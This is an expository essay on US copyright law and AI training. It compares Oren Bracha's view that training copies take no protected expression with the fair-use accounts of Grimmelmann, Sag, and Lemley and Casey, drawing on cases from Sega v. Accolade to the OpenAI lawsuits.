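# Oren Bracha on machine reading and copyright, compared with Grimmelmann, Sag, and Lemley and Casey

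## How a copyright claim over AI training is decided

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted. To train a model on a novel or a news article, a company must make a digital copy of it. Usually no person reads that copy. Software extracts statistical patterns from it, and the finished model generates new text. Novelists, picture agencies and newspapers, including The New York Times, have sued over this in the United States. Their broadest claim is that the copying infringes copyright even if the model never reproduces any part of the copied work.

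Four accounts by American legal scholars start from the fact that no person reads a copy made for a computer to process, but they differ over how that fact matters in law. Oren Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, argues that a training copy, a digital copy made to train a model, takes nothing that copyright protects. A court would therefore not need to consider fair use, the American defence that excuses some copying after weighing four factors. James Grimmelmann (2015), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, describes how courts applying fair use came "almost by accident" to treat reading by computers as harmless. Matthew Sag, beginning with *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology* (2009), developed a principle of non-expressive use, under which copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to the public should not infringe. Mark Lemley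 and Bryan Casey, in *Fair Learning* (2021), defend copying for machine learning as fair use.

### What training does with a text

In a 2025 ruling, Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the New York cases against OpenAI, divided the building of a model into three stages, which are collection, training and output. The Department of Justice quotes that ruling in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which takes OpenAI's side on training. A developer copies works during collection, to gather and store them, and again during training, to feed them through the model.

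OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a parallel suit by book authors, describes training step by step, though OpenAI is an interested party. Software removes duplicate texts and splits the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then translates each token into a number. The model is a network of up to trillions of numerical weights, which start out random. At each step the model receives an excerpt, such as "drink red wine with", and computes a probability for each candidate next word, perhaps 35 per cent for "chicken" and 20 per cent for "beef". The training algorithm measures the gap between this forecast and the actual next word, then adjusts the weights. The cycle repeats millions of times. Developers occasionally test the model on text they have held back, to see whether it has learned general patterns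 or only the peculiarities of its training data.

Training produces a set of weights from which a computer can calculate likely continuations of any text. In its brief, OpenAI states that the model stores no particular excerpt during training, but adds that the model may encode a passage that recurs often in the data, such as a much-quoted page of a famous book, as though it were a common idiom. Researchers call this memorisation. If a user then supplies the opening words, the model may complete the passage verbatim, which researchers call regurgitation. So the premise that nobody reads the copy holds for the training copy but may fail for the model's output.

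### The questions in order

**Was there a copy?** Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work in copies. Section 101 defines a copy as a material object that holds the work in a form people can perceive or reproduce, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The last phrase covers copies that only a machine can read. In *White-Smith v. Apollo* (1908), the Supreme Court had held that player-piano rolls were not copies of the music because no one could read them by eye. Congress reversed the rule a year later because, as Grimmelmann points out, the rolls still produced sounds for human ears. A copy must also last, and in 2008 an appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a computer's memory was too short. Stored training files easily meet the statutory definition, and even Bracha writes that they "certainly do".

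**Did the defendant take protected expression?** To find infringement, courts since *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946) have asked first whether the defendant copied from the plaintiff, and then whether the copying was improper. The second question brings in the subject matter rules, under which copyright covers expression, the particular form an author gives to ideas and facts. Section 102(b) excludes ideas, procedures, systems, methods of operation and discoveries, however much labour went into them.

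Courts apply these rules by filtering out the material that copyright doesn't protect. Suppose a novelist borrows from an earlier book the date of a battle, the stock device of an intercepted letter and two pages of dialogue. The court sets aside the date as a fact and the letter as a convention of the genre, then asks whether the dialogue in the two books is substantially similar. The plaintiff loses if no protected material is left to compare. If what remains is substantially similar, the plaintiff has shown prima facie infringement, so the defendant is liable unless it proves a defence.

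The filtering step can look like a formality for a training copy, because the file reproduces the whole novel word for word. Most courts and scholars have treated it as one, but Bracha's argument depends on the step raising a real question.

**Was the use fair?** Section 107 provides that fair use is not infringement, and names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as typical purposes. For any use, on that list or off it, the court must consider four factors:

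1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with fiction enjoying stronger protection than factual or functional writing;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The statute assigns no weights to the four fair-use factors. In 1985 the Supreme Court called the fourth "undoubtedly the single most important". In 1994 it stressed the first, asking whether a use is transformative, meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or different character, rather than merely supplanting the original. Courts assess each use of a work separately. In *Sony* (1984), the Supreme Court held that recording television programmes at home for private viewing was fair, but warned that reselling the same recordings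 might not be.

The burden of proof also shifts at this stage, from the plaintiff, who must prove copying and the taking of protected expression, to the defendant, who must prove fair use. In the federal courts of New York, however, the copyright owner must at least identify a market that the use has harmed. In practice, defendants often go straight to fair use. For the purposes of its motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it used one or more of the 212 books at issue, and argues only that the use was fair. In its brief, OpenAI does argue that training draws on unprotected material, but under the second factor, where this is one consideration among several. If a court accepted the same argument at the filtering step, it would defeat the claim over training.

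**Do the outputs infringe?** When a chatbot prints a passage from a novel, a person does read it, and the court has to go through the same questions again for that text. Bracha has little doubt that output substantially similar to a protected work may infringe. He thinks it is harder to decide who is liable, since several firms may be involved between the training data and the user's request.

How often a model reproduces text from its training data depends on how it is tested. In the book authors' suit, OpenAI reports that its expert searched a sample of outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 instances of verbatim or near-verbatim text from the books, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' expert gave the models passages from the books and told them to continue. The longest run of text from more than 5.3 million prompts was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*.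 The first test measures ordinary use of a product that OpenAI has trained to refuse requests for such text and fitted with a filter, so it is poor evidence of how much the weights retain. The second is better evidence of that, but few customers prompt the models this way.

Lawyers also disagree about how far training and output can be kept apart. The Department of Justice insists that they are separate uses and that nothing a model might later produce should count against the training. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a California case about training on books, reasoned otherwise in passages that did not decide the outcome. He thought a court could consider market dilution under the fourth factor, meaning whether a model would flood the market with new books that copy nothing from the old ones.

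### From Sega to Google Books

All four accounts interpret a line of decisions that began with a dispute over games for the Sega Genesis console. Accolade, an independent publisher, wanted to sell games for the Genesis. It considered taking a licence but decided against it because Sega would have become the exclusive manufacturer of all Accolade's games. Instead it bought a console and three Sega cartridges, wired in a decompiler, which turns machine code back into code programmers can read, and printed the result. Accolade's engineers annotated the printouts to find what the three programs had in common. They then altered the code and watched the effects until they knew what a game needed to run on the console. They recorded this in a manual of functional descriptions, and Accolade said it wrote its own games from that manual. According to its employees, the only Sega code in those games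 was a header of about 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned a preliminary injunction that Sega had won. Reinhardt (1992) wrote the opinion, and later courts followed its two steps. Accolade had argued that copying at an intermediate stage does not infringe unless the final product resembles the original. Reinhardt disagreed because section 106 draws no such distinction and the files and printouts were copies. Accolade had also argued that section 102(b) made its disassembly lawful, since it had no other way to reach the unprotected ideas in the code. Reinhardt rejected this too, and thought that courts could better address the peculiarities of machine code by considering fair use case by case. This second argument was the closest Accolade came to Bracha's position, but Accolade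 was asking for a general right to disassemble machine code, and the court did not consider whether filtering out the unprotected elements would have left anything for Sega to sue over.

Accolade won on fair use. Reinhardt found that its immediate purpose was to study functional requirements, and that the public gained more independently designed games. He gave Sega's programs weaker protection because no one could examine their unprotected parts without copying them. On market harm, he reasoned that someone who bought Accolade's "Ishido" might easily buy Sega's "Altered Beast" as well. Only the third factor, the amount copied, favoured Sega, because Accolade had copied entire programs, but he gave it very little weight. Under the ruling, disassembly is fair use only if there is no other way to reach the unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Sega remained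 free to sue over the finished games.

Sega v. Accolade is an imperfect match for AI training in one respect, because Accolade's engineers closely read the copies they made. Grimmelmann takes from the case that the engineers did not read the games as customers would, by playing them for entertainment, and that Accolade's own customers never received Sega's expression. He derives from this the principle that non-expressive reading is not infringement.

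York University's *“Fair Use” Helps in Battle Against Plagiarism of Student Papers* recounts *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), in which four high school students sued the company behind Turnitin, which uses software to check essays for plagiarism and can archive them for later comparisons. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit found fair use. According to a summary by the U.S. Copyright Office, it called the archive transformative because its purpose was unrelated to the essays' expressive content. The archive reduced demand from later students who wanted to reuse the papers, but the court held that copyright does not protect against that kind of harm. The judges also mentioned that no employee read the archived essays. Grimmelmann finds this odd because, if checking for plagiarism is a transformative use, it should not matter whether a computer or a clerk does it.

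*Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) concerned a database of scanned books from Google's partner libraries. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that copying whole books to make them searchable was fair use, and remarked that authors do not write to enable text searches. The plaintiffs warned that hackers might steal the files, but the court considered the danger speculative. Grimmelmann notes that at least four physical copies of millions of books existed, but that they did not count because the record contained no evidence that people were likely to read them.

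A year later the same court decided *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of books, let the public search them and displayed snippets around the search terms. It also let participating libraries download scans of the books they had supplied. The court examined search, snippets and library downloads separately and approved all three. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article had given courts the idea of transformative use, wrote that the amount copied matters less than the amount the public can see and use as a substitute for the book.

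*Sega* is the only one of these four decisions that involved new works competing with the plaintiff's own. The other three protected tools for searching or checking. *Sega* is therefore the nearest precedent for a model that writes, but it does not bind the New York judge in the OpenAI cases. *HathiTrust* and *Google Books* do, because they come from the appeals court above that judge.

### Where each author would end the claim

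Bracha would stop at the second question. He argues that once the court filters out everything unprotected, nothing in a training copy remains to compare, and that *Sega* reached the right result for the wrong reason. The developer would win without proving a defence, and any claim over outputs would go ahead separately.

The other three accounts go on to the third question, fair use. Lemley and Casey come closest to Bracha. As Bracha reports their argument, they accept that this kind of copying involves no protected subject matter, but conclude that the digital copy still violates the reproduction right, and so turn to fair use. Sag's principle, as worded, could apply to either question, since it concerns what should "constitute copyright infringement". But according to Bracha, Sag also argues that Congress widened the definition of a copy so far that every reproduction is prima facie infringement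 and must be excused through fair use.

Grimmelmann also arrives at fair use, though mainly by describing what courts have done. He sees a reason for their approach. A blanket exemption for machine reading would have repeated the problem with the piano rolls by allowing copies that eventually reach people. Combining broad infringement with broad fair use instead lets courts separate those copies from ones that only a machine will read.

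## Bracha's argument that a training copy takes no protected expression

Bracha, a law professor at the University of Texas, thinks that both sides in the dispute over training start from the same mistake. Authors argue that the copying infringes and developers argue that fair use excuses it, but both assume that a complete copy of a novel is at least prima facie infringement. He sums up the assumption as "a copy is a copy". His own argument has four steps:

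1. Copyright gives authors control over the value people get from experiencing their expression, and over nothing else in a work.
2. Someone who learns from a novel how to write novels takes something other than that value, and has always been free to do so.
3. A machine that learns from novels does the same, except that it cannot work without making a physical copy.
4. A copy whose expression no one will ever experience is irrelevant to copyright, so the machine's need for one changes nothing.

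### The spillovers principle

Bracha bases the first step on the spillovers principle, a term he adapts from Lemley and Brett Frischmann. Under this principle, the public is free to use whatever is valuable in a work apart from its expression, even if it is worth far more than the expression. Even if Newton had held a modern copyright in the *Principia*, he could not have stopped anyone from using its theories.

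The principle limits copyright in two ways. Subject matter rules keep some material out of copyright, while other rules, including substantial similarity and fair use, limit an author's control over expression. Bracha objects that courts have analyzed training copies and their predecessors under fair use, when subject matter rules should have settled the question first.

Bracha traces the principle to the eighteenth century. England's earlier system of printing privileges had served censorship, but the stated purpose of the Statute of Anne (1710), the first modern copyright act, was the "encouragement of learning". Critics still feared that private rights in books would restrict access to knowledge. Defenders replied that copyright was only a narrow right to multiply copies, and in *Millar v. Taylor* (1769) one judge wrote that a man who learns from an epic poem how to make his own "is at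 liberty" to do so. This history supports Bracha's argument about learning but fits poorly with his argument about copying, because the right the defenders called narrow was the right to make copies.

Bracha also gives an economic justification. Authors need enough control over their books to recover the cost of writing them. Any further control raises prices and obstructs later writers without leading to more books. Nor is it needed to ration books, since one person reading a book doesn't prevent others from reading it. Copyright therefore never aimed to give authors the full value of their work. Bracha mentions practical reasons to permit training, such as the cost of negotiating licences with vast numbers of owners, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He regards the spillovers principle as a fixed part of copyright's structure, which courts should not adjust from case to case.

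### Learning from a novel

Bracha's main example is a historical novel. A reader may learn from it what happened in the Napoleonic wars. By studying it alongside others, the reader may also learn how to write historical novels. Bracha calls this second kind of knowledge meta-knowledge because it concerns how expression works and is not part of the story. Copyright covers neither kind. A novelist would seem ridiculous if she sued another novelist for learning the craft from her books, even if the other's novels outsold hers.

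Bracha applies the same reasoning to competition from new works that a model generates. In his view, lost sales count as copyright harm only if they result from giving people access to protected expression, and a new novel that copies nothing from an earlier one does not give them that access. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* was willing to consider such losses under the fourth fair use factor, but a court following Bracha would not reach that factor.

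Bracha also doubts that copyright suits the problem authors fear. Copyright exists because copying a book costs much less than writing one, so an unrestrained copyist could undersell the author. A model instead threatens authors by making new works more cheaply than they can. It could probably produce the next picture in Andy Warhol's style for less than Warhol himself, even leaving aside what he invested in developing that style. Bracha takes seriously the prospect that people will lose both income and the chance to do creative work, and he would respond by regulating or taxing the technology and supporting human creativity directly.

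Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, identifies a weakness in the comparison with human learning. Human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the copyrighted works they learn from, and copyright gives them no general immunity for copying in order to learn. An aspiring novelist can't photocopy a shelf of books just because she wants to study technique. Bracha could answer that the novelist normally pays for the book and not for what she learns from it, and that she would read her photocopies, whereas no one reads a training copy. That answer is consistent, but it means the comparison with learning can't justify the copying by itself. A person who copies in order to learn may infringe, so a developer's only remaining argument that it does not infringe is that no one reads its copies.

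### The physicalist fallacy

Bracha uses the term "physicalist fallacy" for the belief that making a physical object matters to copyright in itself. He compares a training copy to a book used as a doorstop, a use that has nothing to do with reading. He also imagines a lander that prints a poem on the far side of the moon, where nobody will see it. The lander has made a new copy, but in his view that copy matters no more to copyright than the doorstop does. His real-world example of the fallacy is a line of cases, including *MAI v. Peak* (1993), under which a computer makes a potentially infringing copy whenever it loads a program into memory. The copyright scholar Jessica Litman calls this way of thinking "copy-fetish".

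The moon poem is a closer analogy to training than the doorstop, because the lander makes a copy. But nobody benefits from the poem's text, whereas a developer copies novels because their text is useful. Bracha's answer is the spillovers principle, under which even a very valuable use is free unless the value comes from experiencing the expression. Critics reply that training does draw on expression, an objection that defenders of fair use must also answer.

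Abraham Drassinower, a Canadian copyright scholar whose influence Bracha acknowledges, offers a better argument than either example. *Remarks on Technological Neutrality in Copyright Law as a Subject Matter Problem* (2022) starts from the Canadian statute, which gives authors the right to reproduce a work "in any material form whatever". Under that rule, an engraving can infringe the copyright in a digital photograph, even though the engraving consists of lines cut into a hard surface and the photograph of a series of numbers. A court can treat them as the same work only by disregarding the physical medium and looking at the expression. Drassinower argues that the court must also disregard the medium when this helps the defendant, so that someone who uses only the physical or digital form of a work, and not its expression, has not used the work.

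Drassinower finds an example in caching, the copying that internet providers do to deliver pages faster. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that providers should not be liable for such copies when they make them only for technical reasons. But the court was interpreting a provision about companies that merely supply the means of communication, so the decision gives limited support to a general rule. Drassinower derives the rule from the concept of an original work and thinks it needs no policy justification, while Bracha relies on the purposes that copyright serves.

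### Filtering and merger

Bracha argues that an American court could reach his result with the ordinary infringement test. The court would accept that the training file is a copy of the plaintiff's novel and go on to the filtering step. Bracha argues that it should then filter out the entire text, because no one will experience the expression in the file. The claim would fail because nothing would be left to compare.

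Bracha argues that courts apply subject matter rules to what the defendant took as well as to the plaintiff's work, so the rules can apply to a claim over a novel even though copyright protects novels. Sprigman (2024), *Upsetting Conventional Wisdom Of Copyright Scholarship In the Age of AI*, reviewed a draft of Bracha's article for JOTWELL, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work. One commenter on the review objected that developers do make copies and called the argument "doctrinal hash". Bracha replied that he had never denied the copying, and he compared training to *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), in which the court found that a film had taken only unprotected ideas from a play.

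Filtering a training file would differ from the filtering in *Nichols*. There the court could identify the shared ideas, chiefly a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish family whose children marry, and separate them from the play's dialogue and detail. With a training file, a court would have to filter out every sentence of the novel, yet protect the same sentences in a file meant for someone to read. Courts have used filtering to sort the contents of a work, but Bracha would have them use it to sort copies by purpose, which is close to what the first fair use factor already does. He would call this objection another instance of the physicalist fallacy, because in his view a pattern of characters that no one will read is not expression in copyright's sense. A court would have to accept that definition before it could reach his result by filtering, and the ordinary filtering cases do not require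 it to. Sprigman admired the article but suspected that it would not persuade courts "mired in copyright formalism".

If a court found that the file did contain protected expression, Bracha would turn to merger, a doctrine that goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a case about bookkeeping forms. As he states it, merger lets people copy expression when they cannot otherwise reach the unprotected material in a work, but only as far as necessary. A machine cannot extract patterns from novels without copying the novels, so the expression would merge with the patterns.

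This fallback is weaker than the main argument. Under Drassinower's more usual definition of merger, an idea and its expression merge if there are only one or a few ways to express the idea. There are countless ways to write a novel, and no particular novel is the only way to convey how novels work. Bracha's broader version also resembles Accolade's unsuccessful argument from section 102(b) in *Sega*. Bracha himself thinks it is a stretch even to concede that merger is needed.

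### Why not rely on fair use?

Bracha gives several practical reasons for thinking his rule matters even though developers might win under fair use anyway. Defendants bear the burden of proving fair use. The four factors require detailed evidence, so judges are less able to dismiss a weak claim early. Outcomes are also hard to predict, as Pierre Leval acknowledged in the article that introduced transformative use, and this uncertainty deters people from uses that a court might well have approved. The defence is also expensive, which favours defendants with money. On this reasoning, Bracha's rule would matter more to a small developer or a university laboratory than to OpenAI.

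Fair use may not inherently place the burden of proof on the defendant. Sprigman points out that section 107 describes a fair use as "not an infringement", and that courts treat it as a defence despite those words. If the Supreme Court reversed its position on the burden of proof, part of Bracha's practical case would disappear, but the cost and uncertainty would remain.

Bracha gives more weight to a conceptual objection, that fair use is the wrong doctrine for a question about subject matter. His example is Oracle's lawsuit against Google for copying code from the Java programming language. A trial judge held in 2012 that copyright did not protect the material. An appeals court disagreed but left fair use open, a jury then found the copying fair, and the appeals court overturned that finding. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the copying was fair use, over a sharp dissent. Bracha thinks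 the dispute was always about subject matter, and that the final ruling offers little guidance for later cases.

The Java litigation shows how long a fair use dispute can last. It is weaker evidence that subject matter rules are simpler, because the trial judge and the appeals court disagreed about those too.

### The words of the statute

*Sega* is the obvious authority against Bracha, because the court relied on the plain language of the Copyright Act. Bracha replies that the definition of a copy does not list everything a plaintiff needs to win. A copy infringes only if it is substantially similar to protected expression, and a defendant is directly liable only if it acted with "volition", meaning that it did the copying itself and did not merely own a machine that others used. Courts apply both requirements even though neither appears in the text of the Act. Section 102(b) of the Act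 expressly excludes ideas from protection.

This reply refutes the claim that the definition settles the matter, but it doesn't show that courts already recognise the limit Bracha proposes. Substantial similarity concerns the content of two works, and volition, as Grimmelmann explains, determines which of several parties counts as the copier. Neither rule excuses someone who deliberately copies a whole book on the ground that no one will read the copy.

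In *Canadian Broadcasting Corp. v. SODRAC* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar question about digital copies that a broadcaster had made purely as a technical step in preparing its programmes. The majority held that these copies were reproductions under the Copyright Act, and that the principle of treating old and new technologies alike could not override the statute's plain meaning. Drassinower criticises the decision, and it does not bind American courts, but it suggests that judges may hesitate to adopt Bracha's rule without a clearer basis in legislation.

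### Copies that no one has read yet

Another objection is that a bootlegger caught with a warehouse full of pirated books has clearly infringed, even though no one has read them. Bracha agrees, and explains that the law does not make plaintiffs prove that anyone read a particular copy because such proof would be costly and often impossible to obtain. But the bootlegger made his copies for people to read, he argues, while human reading is no part of a training copy's purpose or of the process that uses it.

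That distinction works, and it is stricter than one American court's approach. In *Cambridge University Press v. Becker* (2012), a trial judge found no infringement where a university had posted book excerpts online for students but no student had downloaded them. An appeals court later reversed the decision on other grounds. Under Bracha's test, those excerpts would fall within copyright because the university had posted them for people to read.

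However, to apply the distinction, a court would need to know why the developer made its files, who can open them and whether it uses them for anything else. Authors who sue usually can't inspect the developer's systems, and if they plausibly alleged another use, a judge could not easily dismiss the case at the outset. Bracha's approach would still narrow the dispute from four fair use factors to one question, but it might not end lawsuits as early as he hopes.

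### The player piano

The remaining objections concern *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the player-piano case. The Supreme Court regarded a perforated roll as part of a machine, and Paul (2024) recounts in *Punched Holes* that the Court declared the holes were not a form of writing. When Congress reversed the rule in 1909, it also created a compulsory licence, which lets others make recordings without the composer's consent if they pay a fee.

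Bracha reads Sag's *The New Legal Landscape for Text Mining and Machine Learning* (2019) as inferring from the wider definition of a copy that every reproduction is prima facie infringement, and calls this a non sequitur. It makes sense for a piano roll to infringe because its whole purpose is to let people hear music through a device, but no one will enjoy a novel through its training copy, with or without a device.

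Bracha is right about the piano roll, but two features of the present Act favour Sag. The Act defines a copy by whether people *can* perceive the work from it, and anyone with access to a training file can open it and read it. Congress has also enacted an exception for copies of a computer program that are an essential step in running it. Grimmelmann takes the exception as a sign that copies made only for machines are different, but it can equally support Sag, since Congress would have had less reason to exempt such copies if they were already outside copyright. Bracha's reply therefore shows that the definition of a copy is compatible with his rule, but not that Congress intended it.

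The distinction Bracha draws against Sag would answer Grimmelmann's warning that a blanket exemption would repeat the problem with the piano rolls, though Bracha does not address the warning directly. He would exempt only copies that no person will experience, a narrower category than copies that only a machine can read, so a piano roll would still infringe. Grimmelmann draws the line in nearly the same place, but in practice the two approaches differ in who bears the burden of proof. Fair use requires the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, to show that its copies stay inside the machine, while Bracha's approach would require the author to show that they do not.

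### What the argument does not cover

Bracha limits his conclusion to copies that a developer uses strictly for training. It doesn't apply if the developer also uses the same files in a way that gives people access to the expression, and it doesn't excuse output that reproduces a work or is substantially similar to it. He considers output that merely imitates an author's general style lawful, because copyright protects particular works and a style is too abstract to count as expression.

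A company could cross the first of these limits without publishing anything, as happened in a case Grimmelmann discusses. The television provider Dish copied programmes to check that its commercial-skipping feature worked, and used the copies only at its own facilities. A federal court in California held in 2012 that this was not fair use. Grimmelmann finds the result easier to justify because employees watched the copies. By the same reasoning, Bracha's argument might not cover copied novels that a developer's staff read through while preparing a training set.

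Drassinower's more recent work would exempt more copying than Bracha would. Jessica Silbey, reviewing his essay *The Work of Readership in Copyright* for JOTWELL in November 2025, reports his view that copies for personal use also fall outside copyright, because the person making them is not addressing anyone else. She concludes that his principles would make training lawful even when the developer downloaded millions of books without permission. Bracha would not exempt a personal copy made for reading. But his argument, too, seems to protect an unauthorised download if the developer uses the file only for training, since he asks what happens to the expression, not where the file came from. Merger would help such a developer less, because it could have bought the book and copied that.

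Bracha's article does not discuss memorisation. If users can recover long passages of a novel from a model, the novelist may argue that the weights are a copy that does give people access to the novel's expression. Under Bracha's test, the novelist could clearly bring a claim over the recovered passages. The test does not settle whether the model is also an infringing copy when most of its users will never see those passages.

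## How Grimmelmann, Sag, and Lemley and Casey reach fair use

American judges have allowed search engines and plagiarism checkers to copy whole works by ruling that the copying was fair use. No court has adopted Bracha's rule. Grimmelmann, Sag, and Lemley and Casey explain or defend the judges' approach.

### Grimmelmann and the accidental rule

Grimmelmann starts from an idea close to Bracha's, that copyright is about people writing for other people. Courts test for infringement by asking how an audience would perceive two works. Grimmelmann calls the ideal behind this test "romantic readership", because it assumes that readers value a work for what its author put into it. A computer that processes a novel is not part of the novelist's audience in that sense. Bracha derives his rule from copyright's purpose, while Grimmelmann describes how judges unintentionally arrived at a similar rule,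 one case at a time.

They did it by combining two ideas. The first, from *Sega*, is that copying at an intermediate stage can be fair. The second, from other cases, is that an exact copy can be fair when it serves a new purpose. For example, an appeals court found fair use when a newspaper reprinted nearly nude photographs of a beauty-pageant winner to report on the scandal they had caused, because the pictures informed readers. Together, these ideas protect someone who copies an entire work solely as input to a process that makes no expressive use of it. As Grimmelmann puts it, "nonexpressive uses do not count as reading".

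The rule is hard to apply to services that involve both machines and people. Meltwater collected news articles from 162,000 websites and alerted customers to stories on their chosen topics, and TVEyes did much the same for 1,400 television and radio stations. One New York trial judge ruled against Meltwater, and another ruled for TVEyes. Grimmelmann thinks the facts of the two cases were uncomfortably close, and that the Meltwater judge pictured people reading the news while the TVEyes judge pictured a machine watching more television than anyone could. Lemley and Casey report in *Fair Learning* that an appeals court later rejected the TVEyes ruling. The conflicting rulings support Bracha's complaint that fair use is unpredictable, although his own rule would not have helped either company, since both delivered news to people.

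Grimmelmann considers the rule "impeccably correct" in the cases decided by the time he wrote, but he worries about the behaviour it encourages. A company may be able to copy a thousand radio stations for its computers without infringing, but it infringes if it rebroadcasts even one to listeners. A scholar can run software over a million books for free, while a colleague who reads a few of them closely has to pay. Copyright therefore favours machine readers over the human readers it is supposed to value. The rule also protects good and bad uses alike, including both spam filters and the programs that stitch together scraps of Shakespeare and sports reports to get past them.

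Grimmelmann's most unusual warning is that copyright law, by permitting the copying, may slightly raise the chance that a superintelligent machine destroys humanity. Free access to everything people have written speeds up work on more capable AI systems, but he sees much less connection between that access and the work needed to keep them under control. He calls the suggestion tentative and asks which of the four fair use factors covers "existential risk to humanity".

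None of them obviously does, so a court that followed Grimmelmann's account would have little more room for this worry than one that followed Bracha's. Bracha discusses cultural harms rather than catastrophe. He fears lost income, fewer chances to do creative work, and a culture in which machines trained on established styles leave nobody to invent the next Impressionism or hip-hop. His reason for keeping these problems out of copyright would also apply to Grimmelmann's worry. Copyright can make AI more expensive to build and perhaps transfer some money to authors, but it gives judges no way to weigh a technology's wider harms and benefits.

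Grimmelmann differs from Bracha more seriously over machines that can pass for people. Bracha's rule assumes that only human audiences matter. Nobody can observe whether such a machine has any experience of a poem, so a legal test that depends on experience would be impossible to apply. Grimmelmann suggests that courts could look at behaviour instead. If a machine responded to the threat of penalties as a person does, copyright could deter it from copying. Whether copyright should do so would depend on the benefits to people.

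### Sag and non-expressive use

In the 2009 passage that Grimmelmann quotes, Sag stated his principle as a rule about infringement, which is compatible with Bracha's position. Sag's 2019 article on text mining, which Brauneis quotes, defines a non-expressive use as one not intended to enable "human enjoyment, appreciation, or comprehension of the copied expression". This definition is nearly the same as Bracha's test for a training copy.

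Bracha also agrees with Sag about how basic the principle is, and quotes his remark that copyright's protection of original expression is "a deep fundamental structure" and not an ad hoc compromise. They disagree about when a court should apply it, because Sag's reading of the statute leads him to fair use. By 2023, in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, Sag explicitly described the earlier technology cases as holding that non-expressive uses should be treated as fair use.

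Sag's 2023 article also changed what a court would have to examine. His 2019 definition concerns the purpose of the copy. In 2023, as Brauneis quotes him, he wrote that machine learning qualifies as non-expressive use "so long as the outputs are not substantially similar" to particular expression in the training data. Memorisation therefore limits his defence, because a model that can reproduce its training data may communicate the original expression to a new public. For Bracha, such output would not change the status of the training copy.

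Sag thinks most training stays within the limit. In his example, a model trained on many pictures of coffee cups learns the features cups share, then draws a plain white cup that matches none of the originals. Memorisation is more likely when the data contains many duplicates of a work, when a picture has an unusual caption, or when the model is large relative to its training data.

Cartoon characters are a harder case, which Sag calls the Snoopy problem. Copyright protects a well-developed character as well as the individual drawings of it. A model trained on thousands of different pictures of Snoopy can learn his features just as it learns those of a cup, without memorising any one picture. Nobody owns the general appearance of a cup, but a drawing of Snoopy in a new pose may still infringe. The more abstractly copyright protects something, the more likely a model is to copy it by generalising,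 even though Sag otherwise offers generalising as evidence that training is harmless. He recommends precautions such as removing duplicates and filtering outputs.

The Snoopy problem is less of a threat to Bracha's argument, because he treats training and output separately. But this separation gives developers less reason to take precautions against memorisation, because they would be liable only for the outputs. Under Sag's approach, a developer that ignores memorisation also risks losing its defence for the training itself.

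### Lemley and Casey on learning

*Fair Learning* appeared before ChatGPT, and many of its examples are systems that recognise things. A self-driving car needs photographs of stop signs to learn what a stop sign looks like, and the photographer's framing is irrelevant to that purpose. Lemley and Casey argue that a court should presume the first fair use factor favours someone who copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts. They also argue that the second and third factors should not defeat the defence, so it would cover novels as well as factual works and complete copies as well as extracts. The fourth factor should outweigh the first only if the use directly interferes with the work's core market.

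They also have practical reasons. Training sets contain works by thousands or millions of owners, so requiring a licence from each would prevent the use without getting the owners paid. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per work, enough to ruin a company that copied millions of works. Narrower datasets would also produce worse systems, including face recognition that fails more often for racial minorities. Developers have since bought licences from several large publishers, which weakens the argument that licensing is impractical for those publishers' works, but not for photographs whose owners can't be traced.

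Lemley and Casey also see the danger of abuse. They mention Clearview AI, which collected more than three billion photographs from the internet for a facial recognition service it licensed to police. Like Bracha, they think copyright is the wrong tool for regulating such uses. Lemley represented Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit filed two years after the article appeared. He dropped the company as a client in January 2025 but maintained that it was right about copyright.

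Of the three justifications for fair use, the one in *Fair Learning* is closest to Bracha's. Lemley and Casey write that learning is fair because the value comes from the part of a work that copyright leaves to the public, not because a machine does it or because it happens out of public view. That is essentially Bracha's spillovers principle. In a footnote, Bracha says that they see the subject matter point clearly but fall into the "trap of physicalism", perhaps out of deference to existing case law.

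The footnote leaves out one of Lemley and Casey's reasons. According to *Fair Learning*, merger and similar doctrines limit protection for works made up mostly of facts, ideas or functions, but many works in a training set are ordinary creative works, which copyright fully protects. The difficulty is that the copier wants something other than what copyright protects, and Lemley and Casey think fair use is the place to consider a copier's purpose. Bracha can answer that infringement also depends on what the defendant took. But that answer relies on his contested view that a complete copy takes no expression if no one will read it, so the disagreement is about more than deference to precedent.

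Lemley and Casey's defence depends on the developer's purpose, so it weakens when the developer wants the expression itself. For a system trained to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande, they suggest that a court might still protect the learning and judge the songs separately, much as people are allowed to learn music by singing other people's songs. A system that recognises Grande-like songs to catch infringers would raise little concern, and one that writes parodies should have the same protection as a human parodist. But a machine that writes new pop songs in the style of Taylor Swift seems to them "more substitutive than transformative", and fair use is unlikely to protect its songs if they are similar enough to infringe.

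Lemley and Casey do not settle whether training is unfair when its purpose is to use a work's expression. They say this purpose makes the case closer, partly because the output competes in the artist's core market. They later suggest that even learning from expressive features may be a non-expressive benefit. Bracha, by contrast, treats an artist's general style as unprotected, and competition from songs that copy no protected expression as irrelevant.

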